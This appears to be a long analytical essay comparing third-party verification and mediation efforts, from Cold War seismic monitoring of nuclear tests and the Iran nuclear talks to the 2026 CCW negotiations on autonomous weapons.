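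Seismic stations close to a test site are useful because a distant earthquake can hide a small explosion. In a 1979 record from Norwegian instruments, an earthquake hides a half-kiloton Soviet test at frequencies of about one to three cycles a second, but at three to five cycles most of the earthquake's signal disappears and the test stands out. Higher frequencies fade faster with distance, so instruments near the site record more of them.

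Another example came on 1 August 1986, six days before the plan came out, when seismographs recorded a tremor near Novaya Zemlya, where earthquakes are uncommon. Smith, in *Geosciences*, reports that regional data were not enough to identify it, and that records from more distant stations later showed it was an earthquake. Stations at the test site would presumably have identified it sooner.

The plan acknowledged that some existing stations might have outdated instruments or be in the wrong places, problems that observers could report but not fix. It also did not specify who would rule on a disputed event. The six countries could perhaps have resolved these issues at the experts' meeting. But the plan also required both powers to stop testing, which the six could not make them do, and the United States continued to test.

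### Three stations in Kazakhstan

When the six met in Ixtapa, American seismologists had already been working near Semipalatinsk for a month. Their project began with a conversation in Copenhagen in October 1985, the same month the six made their first offer. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, suggested to von Hippel that the Soviet Union might invite a credible third party to confirm that it was not testing.

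Three candidates to monitor the Soviet test halt came to Moscow in May 1986. One was the network that had organised the six, now renamed Parliamentarians for Global Action. Von Hippel and Kurokawa say it had to drop out because it could not, for political reasons, monitor a halt the United States had not joined. Another was a seismologist at the US Geological Survey, but the Reagan administration would not let his agency take part. That left the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, which signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences within days and quickly raised $1 million from American foundations.

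The team set up the first of three stations on 9 July, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* by Berger, Brune and colleagues. At a scientists' conference in Moscow the same month, the team showed its first recordings, which captured earthquakes but no nuclear tests.

Two accounts agree that the American scientists were in Kazakhstan before the Politburo had approved their presence. According to von Hippel, Velikhov later described a Politburo meeting at which hardliners strongly opposed letting foreigners in. When Gorbachev then suggested dropping the project, Velikhov replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." Velikhov's own account, in Spencer (1997), *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*, is less dramatic. He recalled that he had discussed the idea with Gorbachev beforehand, that others at the meeting wanted more study, and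 that Gorbachev afterwards left him more or less free to act. The Americans' access depended heavily on Velikhov's standing as an adviser to Gorbachev.

The monitoring was also one-sided for two years. Soviet officials wanted stations in Nevada in return, but their scientists could not get in until 1988. Velikhov credited their entry to a letter he sent to Reagan through the head of the US Information Agency. In Spencer's interview *Tom Cochran (NRDC), 1995* (1995), Thomas Cochran, who led the project for the NRDC, recalled that he threatened to sue the administration over visas and that Congress changed the law. The letter, the threat and the change in the law may all have helped.

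### What each project could prove

| | Offer of the six | NRDC and Soviet Academy |
|---|---|---|
| Near the test sites | Five to eight stations at each of three sites | Three stations near Semipalatinsk, later some near Nevada |
| Elsewhere in each country | Observers at 20 to 30 existing stations | Nothing |
| Visits to suspicious sites | Yes | No |
| Condition for starting | Both powers stop testing | Soviet consent and American export permits |
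| Result | Never started | Recordings from July 1986 |

Three stations could not have verified a test ban, because a government might muffle the shock by exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity. Cochran estimated that detecting muffled explosions down to roughly one kiloton would take about 25 stations in the Soviet Union. Without muffling, the same network could detect explosions as small as around 14 tons. His figure falls within the range of 20 to 30 stations that the six had proposed, so on paper their verification system was better.

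The NRDC's aim was more limited. Cochran said one objective was to show that Americans could run stations in the Soviet Union and get the data out, which nobody had done before. The project showed this within weeks, so it did far more to persuade people that monitoring was possible than the six nations' offer did. However, the offer came closer to describing what adequate monitoring would require.

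Even this demonstration had limits. When Soviet testing was about to resume in February 1987, the Americans shut down the station they staffed and assumed that the Soviets would do the same at the other two, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests*. Later that year the team used chemical explosions to measure how well the rock carried seismic waves. Velikhov said that the hard rock at Semipalatinsk transmits them much better than the softer ground in Nevada, so a Soviet test looked larger from abroad than an American test of the same size. He thought this explained American charges that the Soviets had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit in a 1974 treaty. Cochran said only that the data helped to refine the numbers used to estimate the size of Soviet tests.

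The NRDC was not neutral. It wanted a test ban, which in Kydd's models would be a reason to doubt its assurances. But it gave Congress seismograms that any seismologist could examine, so Congress did not have to take its word. The six nations had likewise promised to share data and analyze it jointly. When a third party's motives are open to question, publishing the evidence may matter more than appearing impartial.

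### The effect on Washington and Moscow

Von Hippel said that the stations had "a huge impact" on Congress. In August 1986 the House of Representatives passed a measure to stop American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union also held back. But there was support for restraint before the stations were set up. In December 1985, according to Time, 46 senators had urged Reagan to resume talks on a test ban. Congress did not force a halt until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, with a law that also required talks on a complete ban. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), written by three participants, connects these events in a single story that leads to the test ban treaty of 1996. The connection is plausible, but the law came six years after the House vote, and the Cold War ended in between.

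The link to the governments' own verification agreements is closer in time. In 1988 each power let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site, using seismographs and a method that tracks the shock wave at close range. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* credits Velikhov, Cochran, von Hippel and a fourth physicist, Roald Sagdeev, with proposing the experiment and breaking the deadlock. Velikhov remembered it differently. He called the close-range method, which American officials favoured, a waste of money, and said Soviet generals had agreed to it because they enjoyed the contact with Americans. The physicists probably made foreign instruments on Soviet soil easier to accept, but the governments decided how to use them. The two powers then ratified the 1974 treaty, with both methods available for verification. The treaty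 limited the size of tests but allowed them to continue, which was much less than the six had asked for.

Karamouzi calls it "quite a stretch" to draw a causal link from the six nations' initiative to the breakthroughs in arms control later in the decade. The order of events supports that caution. The Soviet moratorium came before the six offered to verify it, and Velikhov had been looking at seismic monitoring since 1983 or 1984. Zubok writes in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* that the Politburo already wanted to resume arms talks when Gorbachev took office.

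The six may have helped prolong the moratorium. They wrote to both leaders in February and April 1986, asking them not to test before their next summit. When Gorbachev extended the halt in August, he mentioned the group's appeals. Analysts at FBIS (1986), a US government service that monitored foreign media, thought he did this to show that the decision had international benefits. But he also cited messages from Americans and other Westerners, and he may have cited the group's appeals to support a decision he had already made.

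The case for the scientists' influence is stronger. *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) concludes that an international community of disarmament advocates had considerable success in shaping Soviet security policy in the 1980s, including on nuclear testing. Velikhov could take an idea straight to Gorbachev, bypassing ministries that opposed it, while the six governments had to send letters.

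The six nations' most tangible contribution was probably indirect, through Parliamentarians for Global Action, the legislators' group that had brought them together. The group commissioned Charles Archambeau, an American seismologist, to design a system for checking a joint halt to testing. He proposed clusters of stations around the test sites, the same layout as in the Ixtapa plan. Archambeau then went to the Moscow workshop of May 1986 and brought in the team that set up the NRDC's stations.

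### A second willing party

The six lacked American consent for their plan. They did not obviously lack skill. Sweden's seismologists had been detecting underground tests since the 1960s, India had exploded a device of its own, and the plan relied on existing equipment. The six might also have got access to Soviet sites, since Gorbachev had welcomed their help in principle and had let Americans in during July 1986.

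The six governments could have offered to monitor only the Soviet sites. That might have embarrassed the US government, but it would also have looked like taking the Soviet side, and the plan's authority depended on treating the two powers alike. The NRDC, as a private group, had more freedom. It could accept access from one government and spend two years trying to get it from the other. It still needed American permission to export its seismometers, which it obtained partly through its chairman's connections in the administration. For AI, even a first demonstration of this kind would need a developer's cooperation.

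Private access allowed a demonstration, but a lasting system needed public money and official consent. The US government later began paying for stations in Russia through a consortium of universities. Cochran recalled that the same seismologists ran them and placed the new instruments beside the NRDC's so that officials could say they were not taking over a private group's project. By the time the six nations issued a declaration for their fifth anniversary in June 1989, American and Soviet scientists had measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites under an agreement that gave no role to any third country.

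## Brazil, Turkey, Oman and the Iranian nuclear programme

The Six-Nation Initiative never got a signature from either superpower. In May 2010 Brazil and Turkey got Iran to sign a text about its nuclear programme, but the United States rejected the deal. Three years later Oman, which had drafted nothing, hosted secret talks that led to an agreement. All three states mediated between the same two governments over the same programme, so it is easier to see what affected the outcome here than in the Cold War cases.

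The dispute is about enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits most easily. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, fuel for most power reactors contains 3% to 5%, and a bomb usually needs about 90%. Enriching uranium to 20% takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Iran says its programme is peaceful. From 2006 the Security Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment until inspectors could confirm this, and Iran refused.

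### A fuel swap for a medical reactor

In June 2009 Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that a Tehran reactor that makes medical isotopes was running out of fuel. The reactor needs uranium enriched to 20%, which Iran was not yet making. The United States and Russia proposed a swap in which Iran would send 1,200 kg of its low-enriched uranium abroad, Russia would enrich it further, and France would make it into fuel. At a press briefing transcribed in Iran Watch's *Background Briefing on Nuclear Nonproliferation Efforts with Regard to Iran* (2010), an American official later said the swap was attractive because it would remove about 80% of Iran's low-enriched uranium from the country, and Iran would need about a year to build up enough for one bomb again.

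Iran accepted this in principle on 1 October 2009, at a private meeting with the Americans in Geneva, and then backed away. It did not want to give up its uranium before it had the fuel. The head of the IAEA suggested keeping the uranium in Turkey in the meantime, but Iran insisted on either a simultaneous exchange on its own soil or an exchange in small batches. In February 2010 it began enriching uranium to 20% itself, although it could not yet make the fuel plates.

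At the time, Brazil and Turkey held temporary seats on the Security Council and opposed new sanctions. Crail's *Brazil, Turkey Broker Fuel Swap With Iran* reports that three days before the deal, President Lula of Brazil put his chances of success at 99%, while Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, put them at 30%. That day Turkey's prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called off his trip to Tehran because Iran had not changed its position, but he changed his mind two days later.

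The three foreign ministers signed the Tehran Declaration on 17 May. The Turkish Foreign Ministry's *Joint Declaration of the Ministers of Foreign Affairs* (2010) gives the terms:

- Iran would deposit 1,200 kg of low-enriched uranium in Turkey, within a month of a final agreement with the "Vienna Group" (the United States, Russia, France and the IAEA). It would still own the uranium.
- The Vienna Group would deliver 120 kg of reactor fuel within a year.
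- If the parties did not respect the terms, Turkey would return the uranium at Iran's request.

The text also affirmed that Iran, like every party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had a right to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes. Iran's main concession was to send its uranium abroad first, which it had refused to do for seven months.

### Obama's letter to Lula

Obama had met Lula and Erdoğan at a nuclear summit in April and, as Diehl recounts, followed up with a letter. In it, Obama told Lula on 20 April that exporting 1,200 kg of uranium "would build confidence and reduce regional tensions", and urged Brazil to impress on Iran the offer to hold the uranium in Turkey. According to Britské listy's *Obama's Letter to Lula about Iran* (2010), a São Paulo newspaper obtained the letter in late May, before the Vienna Group had formally answered, and concluded that the declaration had met Obama's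 requests point by point.

But in the same letter, Obama questioned whether Iran would deal with Brazil in good faith and wrote that "we will pursue sanctions on the timeline that I have outlined" (Indymedia UK, 2010).

The letter did not mention Iran's enrichment to 20%, which had begun ten weeks earlier, or the growth of its stockpile, though the United States later objected to both. Brazil's foreign minister, Celso Amorim, complained that nobody had told him the deal depended on ending 20% enrichment. American officials replied that they had raised the matter in conversation, and that Brazil's UN ambassador had asked Iran's foreign minister about it at a dinner on 7 May. They also said the letter was never meant as negotiating instructions: "we weren't asking Brazil and Turkey to go out and negotiate on our behalf."

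Both sides have a point, because Brazil obtained what the letter described but Washington had never promised that this would be enough. A mediator in Lula's position needed to ask for the complete list of American conditions in writing before going to Tehran. Washington might well have declined, but knowing that would also have been useful.

### The same 1,200 kg, seven months later

Iran kept enriching uranium while the powers argued. The table shows the weight of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, that Iran's main enrichment plant had produced by each date. The figures come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) and three later reports, IAEA (May 2010), IAEA (November 2010) and IAEA (2011).

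| Date | Produced so far | Left after removing 1,200 kg | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2009 | 1,763 kg | 563 kg | 68% |
| 1 May 2010 | 2,427 kg | 1,227 kg | 49% |
| 17 October 2010 | 3,135 kg | 1,935 kg | 38% |
| 1 November 2011 | 4,922 kg | 3,722 kg | 24% |

Crail notes that about 1,200 kg of low-enriched uranium would yield enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. In October 2009 the swap would have left Iran with less than half that amount. Iran produced a little under 120 kg a month over the following winter, and at that rate it would have needed more than five months to get back to 1,200 kg. The Americans had estimated a year because the stock was smaller when they first designed the plan. By May 2010 Iran could have sent away 1,200 kg and still had enough left for a bomb, so the swap would no longer have caused any delay.

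American officials said that Iran's stock had doubled, from about 1,200 kg in September to more than 2,400 kg. This was probably an exaggeration, because they seem to have compared the weight of the uranium alone in the autumn with the weight of uranium hexafluoride in the spring. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center gives the October stock as 1,192 kg of uranium, contained in 1,763 kg of hexafluoride. Measured as hexafluoride throughout, the stock grew by 38% from the end of October, or by about 60% from the 1,500 kg that the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran’s Proposed LEU deal* (2010) gives for the time of the original proposal.

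The objection is sound even with the smaller figures, but it proves less than Washington wanted. The swap would still have reduced Iran's material from enough for two bombs to enough for one. No swap took place, and by late 2011 Iran had enough for four. A deal that had lost much of its original purpose could still have been better than none, if the United States did not have to give up something else for it.

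### Sanctions and the vote of June 2010

The declaration could have derailed a sanctions resolution. The day after it was signed, the Security Council's five permanent members sent a draft resolution to the other ten members. Winning over Russia and China had taken months, and Hillary Clinton, the US secretary of state, argued that Iran had signed the declaration only because the draft was about to appear. Work on sanctions had continued throughout, even though a State Department official had called Lula's visit "perhaps the last big shot at engagement", as SpaceDaily reported.

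The Vienna Group's three governments sent the IAEA their formal reply to Iran on 9 June, the day of the vote. MR Online's *A Lesson in Bad Faith* reproduces the reply's nine objections. Besides the larger stockpile and 20% enrichment, the governments objected to the claimed right to enrich, the lack of a fixed date for removing the uranium, and the clause that let Iran demand it back. They also said nobody could deliver all the fuel within a year; the French manufacturer had said it needed two years.

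A commentary in MR Online by the translator Tomás Rosa Bueno is hostile to Washington, but it fairly points out that the declaration was a basis for talks and that negotiators could have dealt with most of these problems in the final agreement. The return clause and the delivery date look fixable. The 20% enrichment was harder to resolve, because the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation had said on the day of the signing that it would continue whether or not the swap went ahead.

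The Council adopted Resolution 1929 by 12 votes to 2, with Brazil and Turkey against and Lebanon abstaining. It widened the arms embargo and tightened restrictions on Iranian banks and shipping. Turkey's delegate said that the negative replies, which arrived hours before the vote, "had a determining effect on our position", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Additional Sanctions on Iran* (2010). Russia and China had both welcomed the declaration, but both voted for sanctions. Global Issues' *Brazil, Turkey Defy U.S. on Nuke Vote Against Iran* (2010) lists Gabon, Mexico, Nigeria and Uganda as also voting in favour. Brazil and Turkey had not persuaded the other developing countries on the Council, apart from Lebanon, to withhold their votes. Iran had said it would not carry out the exchange under new sanctions, and it never took place.

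### Oman's secret channel

Oman lies across the Strait of Hormuz from Iran and has long been on good terms with both Tehran and Washington. The two governments began contacts through Oman in 2011 and 2012, according to American sources cited by Al-Monitor (2015). In 2012 Iranian officials suggested, through Oman, a meeting in its capital, Muscat. Two American officials, Jake Sullivan and Puneet Talwar, went to see whether higher-level talks were possible. They avoided the big issues and mostly discussed logistics, according to an Associated Press report carried by WBUR (2013). They mainly wanted to learn whether Iran's leaders would negotiate on substance.

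In March 2013 William Burns, the deputy secretary of state, led a larger team to Oman. He travelled in unmarked government planes and used back entrances, according to an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment (2015). Burns's memoir, quoted in The Conversation, says that Oman's intelligence chief met both delegations as they came in, "offered a few brief words of welcome and then departed". The Omanis did not try to write the agreement or sit in on the bargaining.

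According to Ali Akbar Salehi, Iran's foreign minister at the time, Sultan Qaboos of Oman assured Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, in a letter that the American representative had recognised Iran's right to enrich uranium (Informed Comment, 2015). American officials publicly denied ever recognising such a right, so the sultan may have made a hint sound firmer than it was. But Salehi added that Qaboos sent a copy to Obama, which exposed Oman to being caught in a false claim more directly than most mediators are. Washington could have corrected a false report, and Oman would have lost the trust of both sides if it had made one up. Even so, some officials in Tehran remained doubtful after reading the letter.

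Hassan Rouhani won Iran's presidential election in June 2013 on a promise to improve the economy through a nuclear deal. He learned of the talks from Salehi only after the vote, according to a second Al-Monitor (2015) report. The channel gained momentum after Rouhani and Obama exchanged letters in August. American officials told the Associated Press that the last four secret meetings, all held after Rouhani took office, produced much of the interim agreement of November 2013 (MPR News, *How the Iran deal happened*, 2013). By then the two sides were also meeting in Geneva and New York, as ABC News reported, so they no longer depended on Oman for a venue.

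Under the interim agreement, Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5% and diluted or converted its uranium gas enriched to 20%, in return for limited sanctions relief. These terms covered the enrichment that the 2010 declaration had left out. A full agreement followed in 2015, and the United States withdrew from it in 2018.

### Mediation and war in 2025 and 2026

Oman mediated again when talks resumed in April 2025. The delegations sat in separate rooms in Muscat while Omani officials carried messages between them. Further rounds followed until Israel attacked Iran on 13 June. The United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended the talks. A second attempt in February 2026 ended on the 28th, when the United States and Israel launched a much larger war. The attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Ali Larijani, a central figure in the negotiations.

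| Period | Main mediators | What the two sides agreed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | Oman | Further meetings | Israeli and American strikes |
| February 2026 | Oman, joined by others | Nothing final | War from 28 February |
| April 2026 | Pakistan | A two-week ceasefire | Talks in Islamabad failed, and the US blockaded Iran |
| June 2026 | Pakistan | The Islamabad Memorandum, to end the war | Fighting resumed on 8 July |
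| July to early December 2026 | Qatar, Pakistan, Oman, UAE | No new agreement | Deadlock over the Strait of Hormuz |

The war damaged Oman's role as a mediator. Iranian drones hit Omani ports from March, and Pakistan, which borders Iran and had declared itself neutral, became the main mediator. Iran rejected Pakistan's first draft, for a 45-day truce in two phases, and made a ten-point counterproposal before accepting the shorter ceasefire. Presidents Trump and Pezeshkian signed the Islamabad Memorandum remotely on 17 June. American and Iranian experts met twice that month at Bürgenstock in Switzerland, but fighting resumed after Iran attacked merchant ships in the strait.

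In mid-July, Iran said it was still talking to Pakistan, Qatar and Oman to prevent escalation (Pakistan Today, *Iran, Pakistan, Qatar, Oman talks continue to prevent US esc*, 2026). It later said it would hold its fire as long as the United States paused its bombing (Samaa TV, *Iran confirms indirect US talks via Pakistan, Qatar*). *Behind the denials* (Vujanovic, 2026) describes the two governments' conflicting accounts of whether they were negotiating at all. At the time of its writing, they had still not met directly since Bürgenstock.

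In November Qatar gave both sides a draft interim deal, which Xinhua summarised. The United States would lift its blockade and release some frozen Iranian money, and Iran would let inspectors into the nuclear sites that had been bombed. Iran would then reopen the strait under an arrangement with Oman that Washington does not accept. Talks on the nuclear programme, the original dispute, would come only after these steps.

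Having several mediators creates difficulties. Qatar talks mainly to Iran's foreign minister and the speaker of its parliament, while the United Arab Emirates has a line to the commander of the Revolutionary Guards. On 3 December Vice President JD Vance met officials from both Gulf states to hear their reading of Iran's position and make sure they delivered the same American message. The next day Pakistan's prime minister again offered to host talks in Islamabad (Bukhari and Sultan, 2026, *Pakistan PM offers to host Iran, US talks in Islamabad*). Naharnet's *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks* (2026) describes an impasse that had lasted months. In May, Lula gave Trump a copy of the 2010 declaration for the second time, according to The Tribune.

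### Why the Omani talks led to an agreement

Closeness to Washington explains little about why some of these mediation efforts succeeded and others failed. Turkey was a NATO ally and the United States regarded Brazil as a close friend, as the Elcano Royal Institute's *The End of Deference* points out. Oman was no closer to Washington than Turkey was, and its good relations with both the United States and Iran did not prevent the talks of 2025 and 2026 from failing.

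Secrecy is a more plausible explanation for the different outcomes. Lula and Erdoğan announced their deal publicly with a sanctions vote weeks away, so Washington had to accept or reject it in public. In Muscat, either side could explore a concession and drop it without political damage at home. But the secret meetings held before Rouhani's election settled little of substance. Washington would also have raised the same objections to a private text in 2010, though perhaps early enough for Brazil to take them back to Tehran.

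The interim agreement that Oman helped bring about limited Iran's whole enrichment programme, whereas the swap was only a small confidence-building measure. Oman was modest about its own role, and this probably mattered. It brought Iran and the United States together and left the drafting to them, while Brazil and Turkey drafted a text with Iran and then presented it to the United States.

The strongest evidence points to a change in what the two governments wanted. In 2010 the United States wanted sanctions and a halt to all enrichment, and a partial deal threatened the sanctions without stopping enrichment. By late 2013 it was willing to accept limited enrichment, and Iran's new president, Hassan Rouhani, needed relief from sanctions. His election cannot explain why the talks began, since Iran had agreed to them under Ahmadinejad, but it fits the timing of the results. The 2010 sanctions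 plausibly produced the change in Tehran, as American officials could argue. But Iran's output of low-enriched uranium also doubled in the 18 months after the Tehran Declaration, which gave Washington its own reason to settle for less than a complete halt.

Oman still made some difference, although the United States and Iran had managed a private meeting without a mediator in October 2009 and Rouhani would probably have sought talks anyway. When he took office in August 2013, American negotiators already had a working channel to Tehran, and the interim agreement came less than four months later. Without Oman, the two governments would have had to start from nothing that autumn, with opponents in both capitals watching.

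## Autonomous weapons: a large majority and a consensus rule

Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The convention is a framework with five protocols, each on one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. A party is bound only by the protocols it accepts.

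Oman mediated between two governments that, by 2013, both wanted something from a deal. In the CCW talks, most developing countries want a treaty themselves, so they have mostly acted as one side of the negotiation and only occasionally as mediators.

### Early calls for a ban

In the spring of 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who reported to the UN on unlawful killings, asked governments to stop developing autonomous weapons until they had agreed on rules. Pakistan, where American drones had been killing people since 2004, became the first government to call for a ban. By May 2014 Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt and the Holy See had also called for one.

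At the end of 2016 the CCW's members replaced their informal discussions with an expert group open to all of them. India's ambassador, Amandeep Singh Gill, chaired it for its first two years. In 2018 the group agreed on ten nonbinding guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. At the review conference of December 2021 many members asked for treaty negotiations, but Russia, India and the United States were among those that refused.

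Supporters of a treaty then took the issue to regional meetings, where no single opponent could block them. Costa Rica hosted governments from Latin America and the Caribbean in February 2023, the Caribbean Community adopted a declaration that September, and West African governments met in Freetown in April 2024. At all three meetings, governments called for binding rules.

They also went to the General Assembly, which includes the third or so of UN members that are outside the CCW. Seventy states made a joint statement there in 2022, and the first resolution followed a year later, according to Stop Killer Robots (2023), a coalition of campaign groups. The resolutions gradually asked for more. The one in 2023 requested a report on governments' views. The next set up talks in New York open to every state (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*,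 2024). In 2025 the Assembly asked the CCW to finish its work on a text with a view to future negotiations (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). That resolution passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

These totals overstate the support for a treaty. The United States voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024, which asked only for reports and talks, while it opposed binding rules in Geneva.

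### India and the states outside the majority

| Vote | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | China, India, Fiji, Nicaragua, Ukraine; in the Middle East, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye; in the EU, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania |

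The names for 2023 come from the United Nations, and those for 2024 come from Human Rights Watch's *killer robots un vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). Human Rights Watch notes that many of the states on its list have invested heavily in military AI.

India is the most important developing country outside the majority. It has called a binding treaty premature and prefers to keep the subject in the CCW, where the main military powers take part. It moved from voting against in 2023 to abstaining in 2024, but its position in Geneva apparently did not soften. In September 2026 Lex International, a Geneva fund that supports work towards a treaty, still listed India with the United States, Russia and Israel among the key opponents of negotiations, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

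India's position stems partly from its disputed borders with China and Pakistan, which both have large drone forces. India itself used drones against Pakistan in the fighting of May 2025. It would lose more from a ban than Pakistan would, because it has the bigger budget and technology industry. India may also be wary because the Non-Proliferation Treaty fixed the rules on nuclear weapons before India had tested one.

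Türkiye, which exports armed drones to much of Africa and Asia, abstained in both votes, although President Erdoğan called for a UN convention on AI in 2026. Mali and Niger, which voted no in 2023, had military governments that were turning to Russia for security. The division therefore seems to depend less on national income than on whether a country makes these weapons, expects to fight with them or relies on a country that does. This does not explain every case, such as Fiji, which has no obvious stake.

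India has the technical skill to mediate and once chaired the expert group, but it is an awkward choice because it is also a party to the dispute. Gill got agreement on principles in 2018 partly because they required nothing of India, Russia or the United States that those governments had not already accepted.

### The text agreed in September 2026

From 2024 the expert group worked on a "rolling text" that its Dutch chair revised after each round. The group's mandate was to formulate elements of a possible instrument by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Under the drafts, states would ban weapons that nobody could use lawfully. They could use others within limits, such as limits on the type of target or the area and duration of an attack.

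Brazil organised support for negotiating on this text. It spoke for 42 countries in September 2025 and for 47 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The African Group also called the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations. By early September 2026, 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate on it, including 70 of the parties to the CCW, a majority. At some time, 130 states had expressed support for a binding instrument of some kind.

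Far fewer countries take an active part in the drafting. Automated Decision Research recorded statements by or for only 49 countries at the March 2026 session. Russia spoke most often, followed by Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil. Of the 26 most active countries, 13 supported a binding instrument, 8 did not and 5 had not declared a position, so opponents had a much larger share of the discussion than of the membership. Small delegations in Geneva cover many subjects at once, and a government that agrees with a draft has less reason to speak than one that wants to change it.

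On 5 September the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 countries had agreed on a text. Campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it. The text went to the CCW's review conference in November, which had to decide what to do with it because the expert group's mandate was about to end.

### Two plans for a protocol

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the CCW open negotiations on a new protocol. The group would meet for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The seven countries named no specific prohibitions and said only that the talks should build on the September text. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International and wants a treaty, but his day-by-day reports are the most detailed public account of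 the negotiations.

On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, Peru's ambassador and the incoming chair of the committee that would handle the issue, circulated a compromise. It kept the aim of a draft protocol but moved the deadline to 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of two years, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). This gave sceptical governments an extra year and slightly increased the total negotiating time, to 30 days. Schialer acted as a mediator by drafting a text that neither side had to propose. He and Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who would preside over the conference, then began private consultations.

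The next day, 29 October, 163 states voted for that autumn's General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons.

### Five days in November

The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda in a dispute over whether the European Union, an observer, could speak. Delegates never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and negotiated informally all week. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, quotes Tariq Rauf, a former verification official at the International Atomic Energy Agency, who said that many delegations have come to see the EU as hypocritical because it speaks forcefully about Ukraine but says little about Gaza. Russia presumably objected in order to cause delay, but some delegations may have sympathized.

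A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the week. At the halfway point, 98 states supported or were open to a binding instrument, according to a Stop Killer Robots count cited in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The table tracks the wording from then on, as reported in Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

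| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that was presumed to be a protocol, then the same without the presumption |
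| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its delegation said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. This kind of claim helps in bargaining because the other side cannot check it, and at two in the morning there is little time to ask for new instructions. The majority gave way at each step and got almost nothing in return except an agreement to keep talking.

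### What Russia and the United States argued

Russia argued that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Those laws require an attacker, whatever weapon it uses, to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Russia also said the talks should balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) reports that Maria Zakharova, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, called it premature to say that the time had come for restrictions or bans.

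The United States was willing to keep working by consensus on an instrument, provided it was not binding. It has long argued in the CCW that autonomy can make weapons more accurate and so spare civilians, and that a broad ban would prevent this. A voluntary text is also quicker to revise as the technology changes, and the countries that build the weapons are more likely to accept it.

These arguments have some merit, because the existing rules do apply and a definition written in 2026 could soon be out of date. But the laws of war depend on a commander being able to judge what an attack will do. If a weapon chooses its own targets hours after launch, it is unclear whose judgement the law should apply to. Most of the governments at the conference held that the existing rules were not written for such decisions. The Russian and American arguments also lead to different conclusions. If current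 law is enough, even a voluntary instrument is unnecessary, yet the United States was prepared to write one.

### How one objection outweighs ninety-eight

The CCW decides by consensus, as the reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty do, so Russia could block any mandate on its own. Suppose the members rate possible mandates from 0, which means no further talks, to 10, which means negotiations on a treaty with firm bans. The majority wants 8 but would take 2 over no further talks, and Russia will accept nothing above 2. The result is 2, and it would still be 2 if the majority grew from 98 states to 127. Brazil's year of collecting signatures could not change that result because Russia, which had the strongest objection, was not among the new supporters.

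The expiry of the old mandate weakened the majority's position by putting time pressure only on the majority. If the conference had failed to agree, the expert group would have ceased to exist, which would have suited a government that wanted no rules.

A mediator could do little about this, because neither Russia nor the United States wanted to commit to binding rules. Schialer's draft might have helped if each had wanted a protocol but distrusted the other's wording. To change their positions, somebody would have had to offer them something or make refusal damaging to them, and Peru could do neither.

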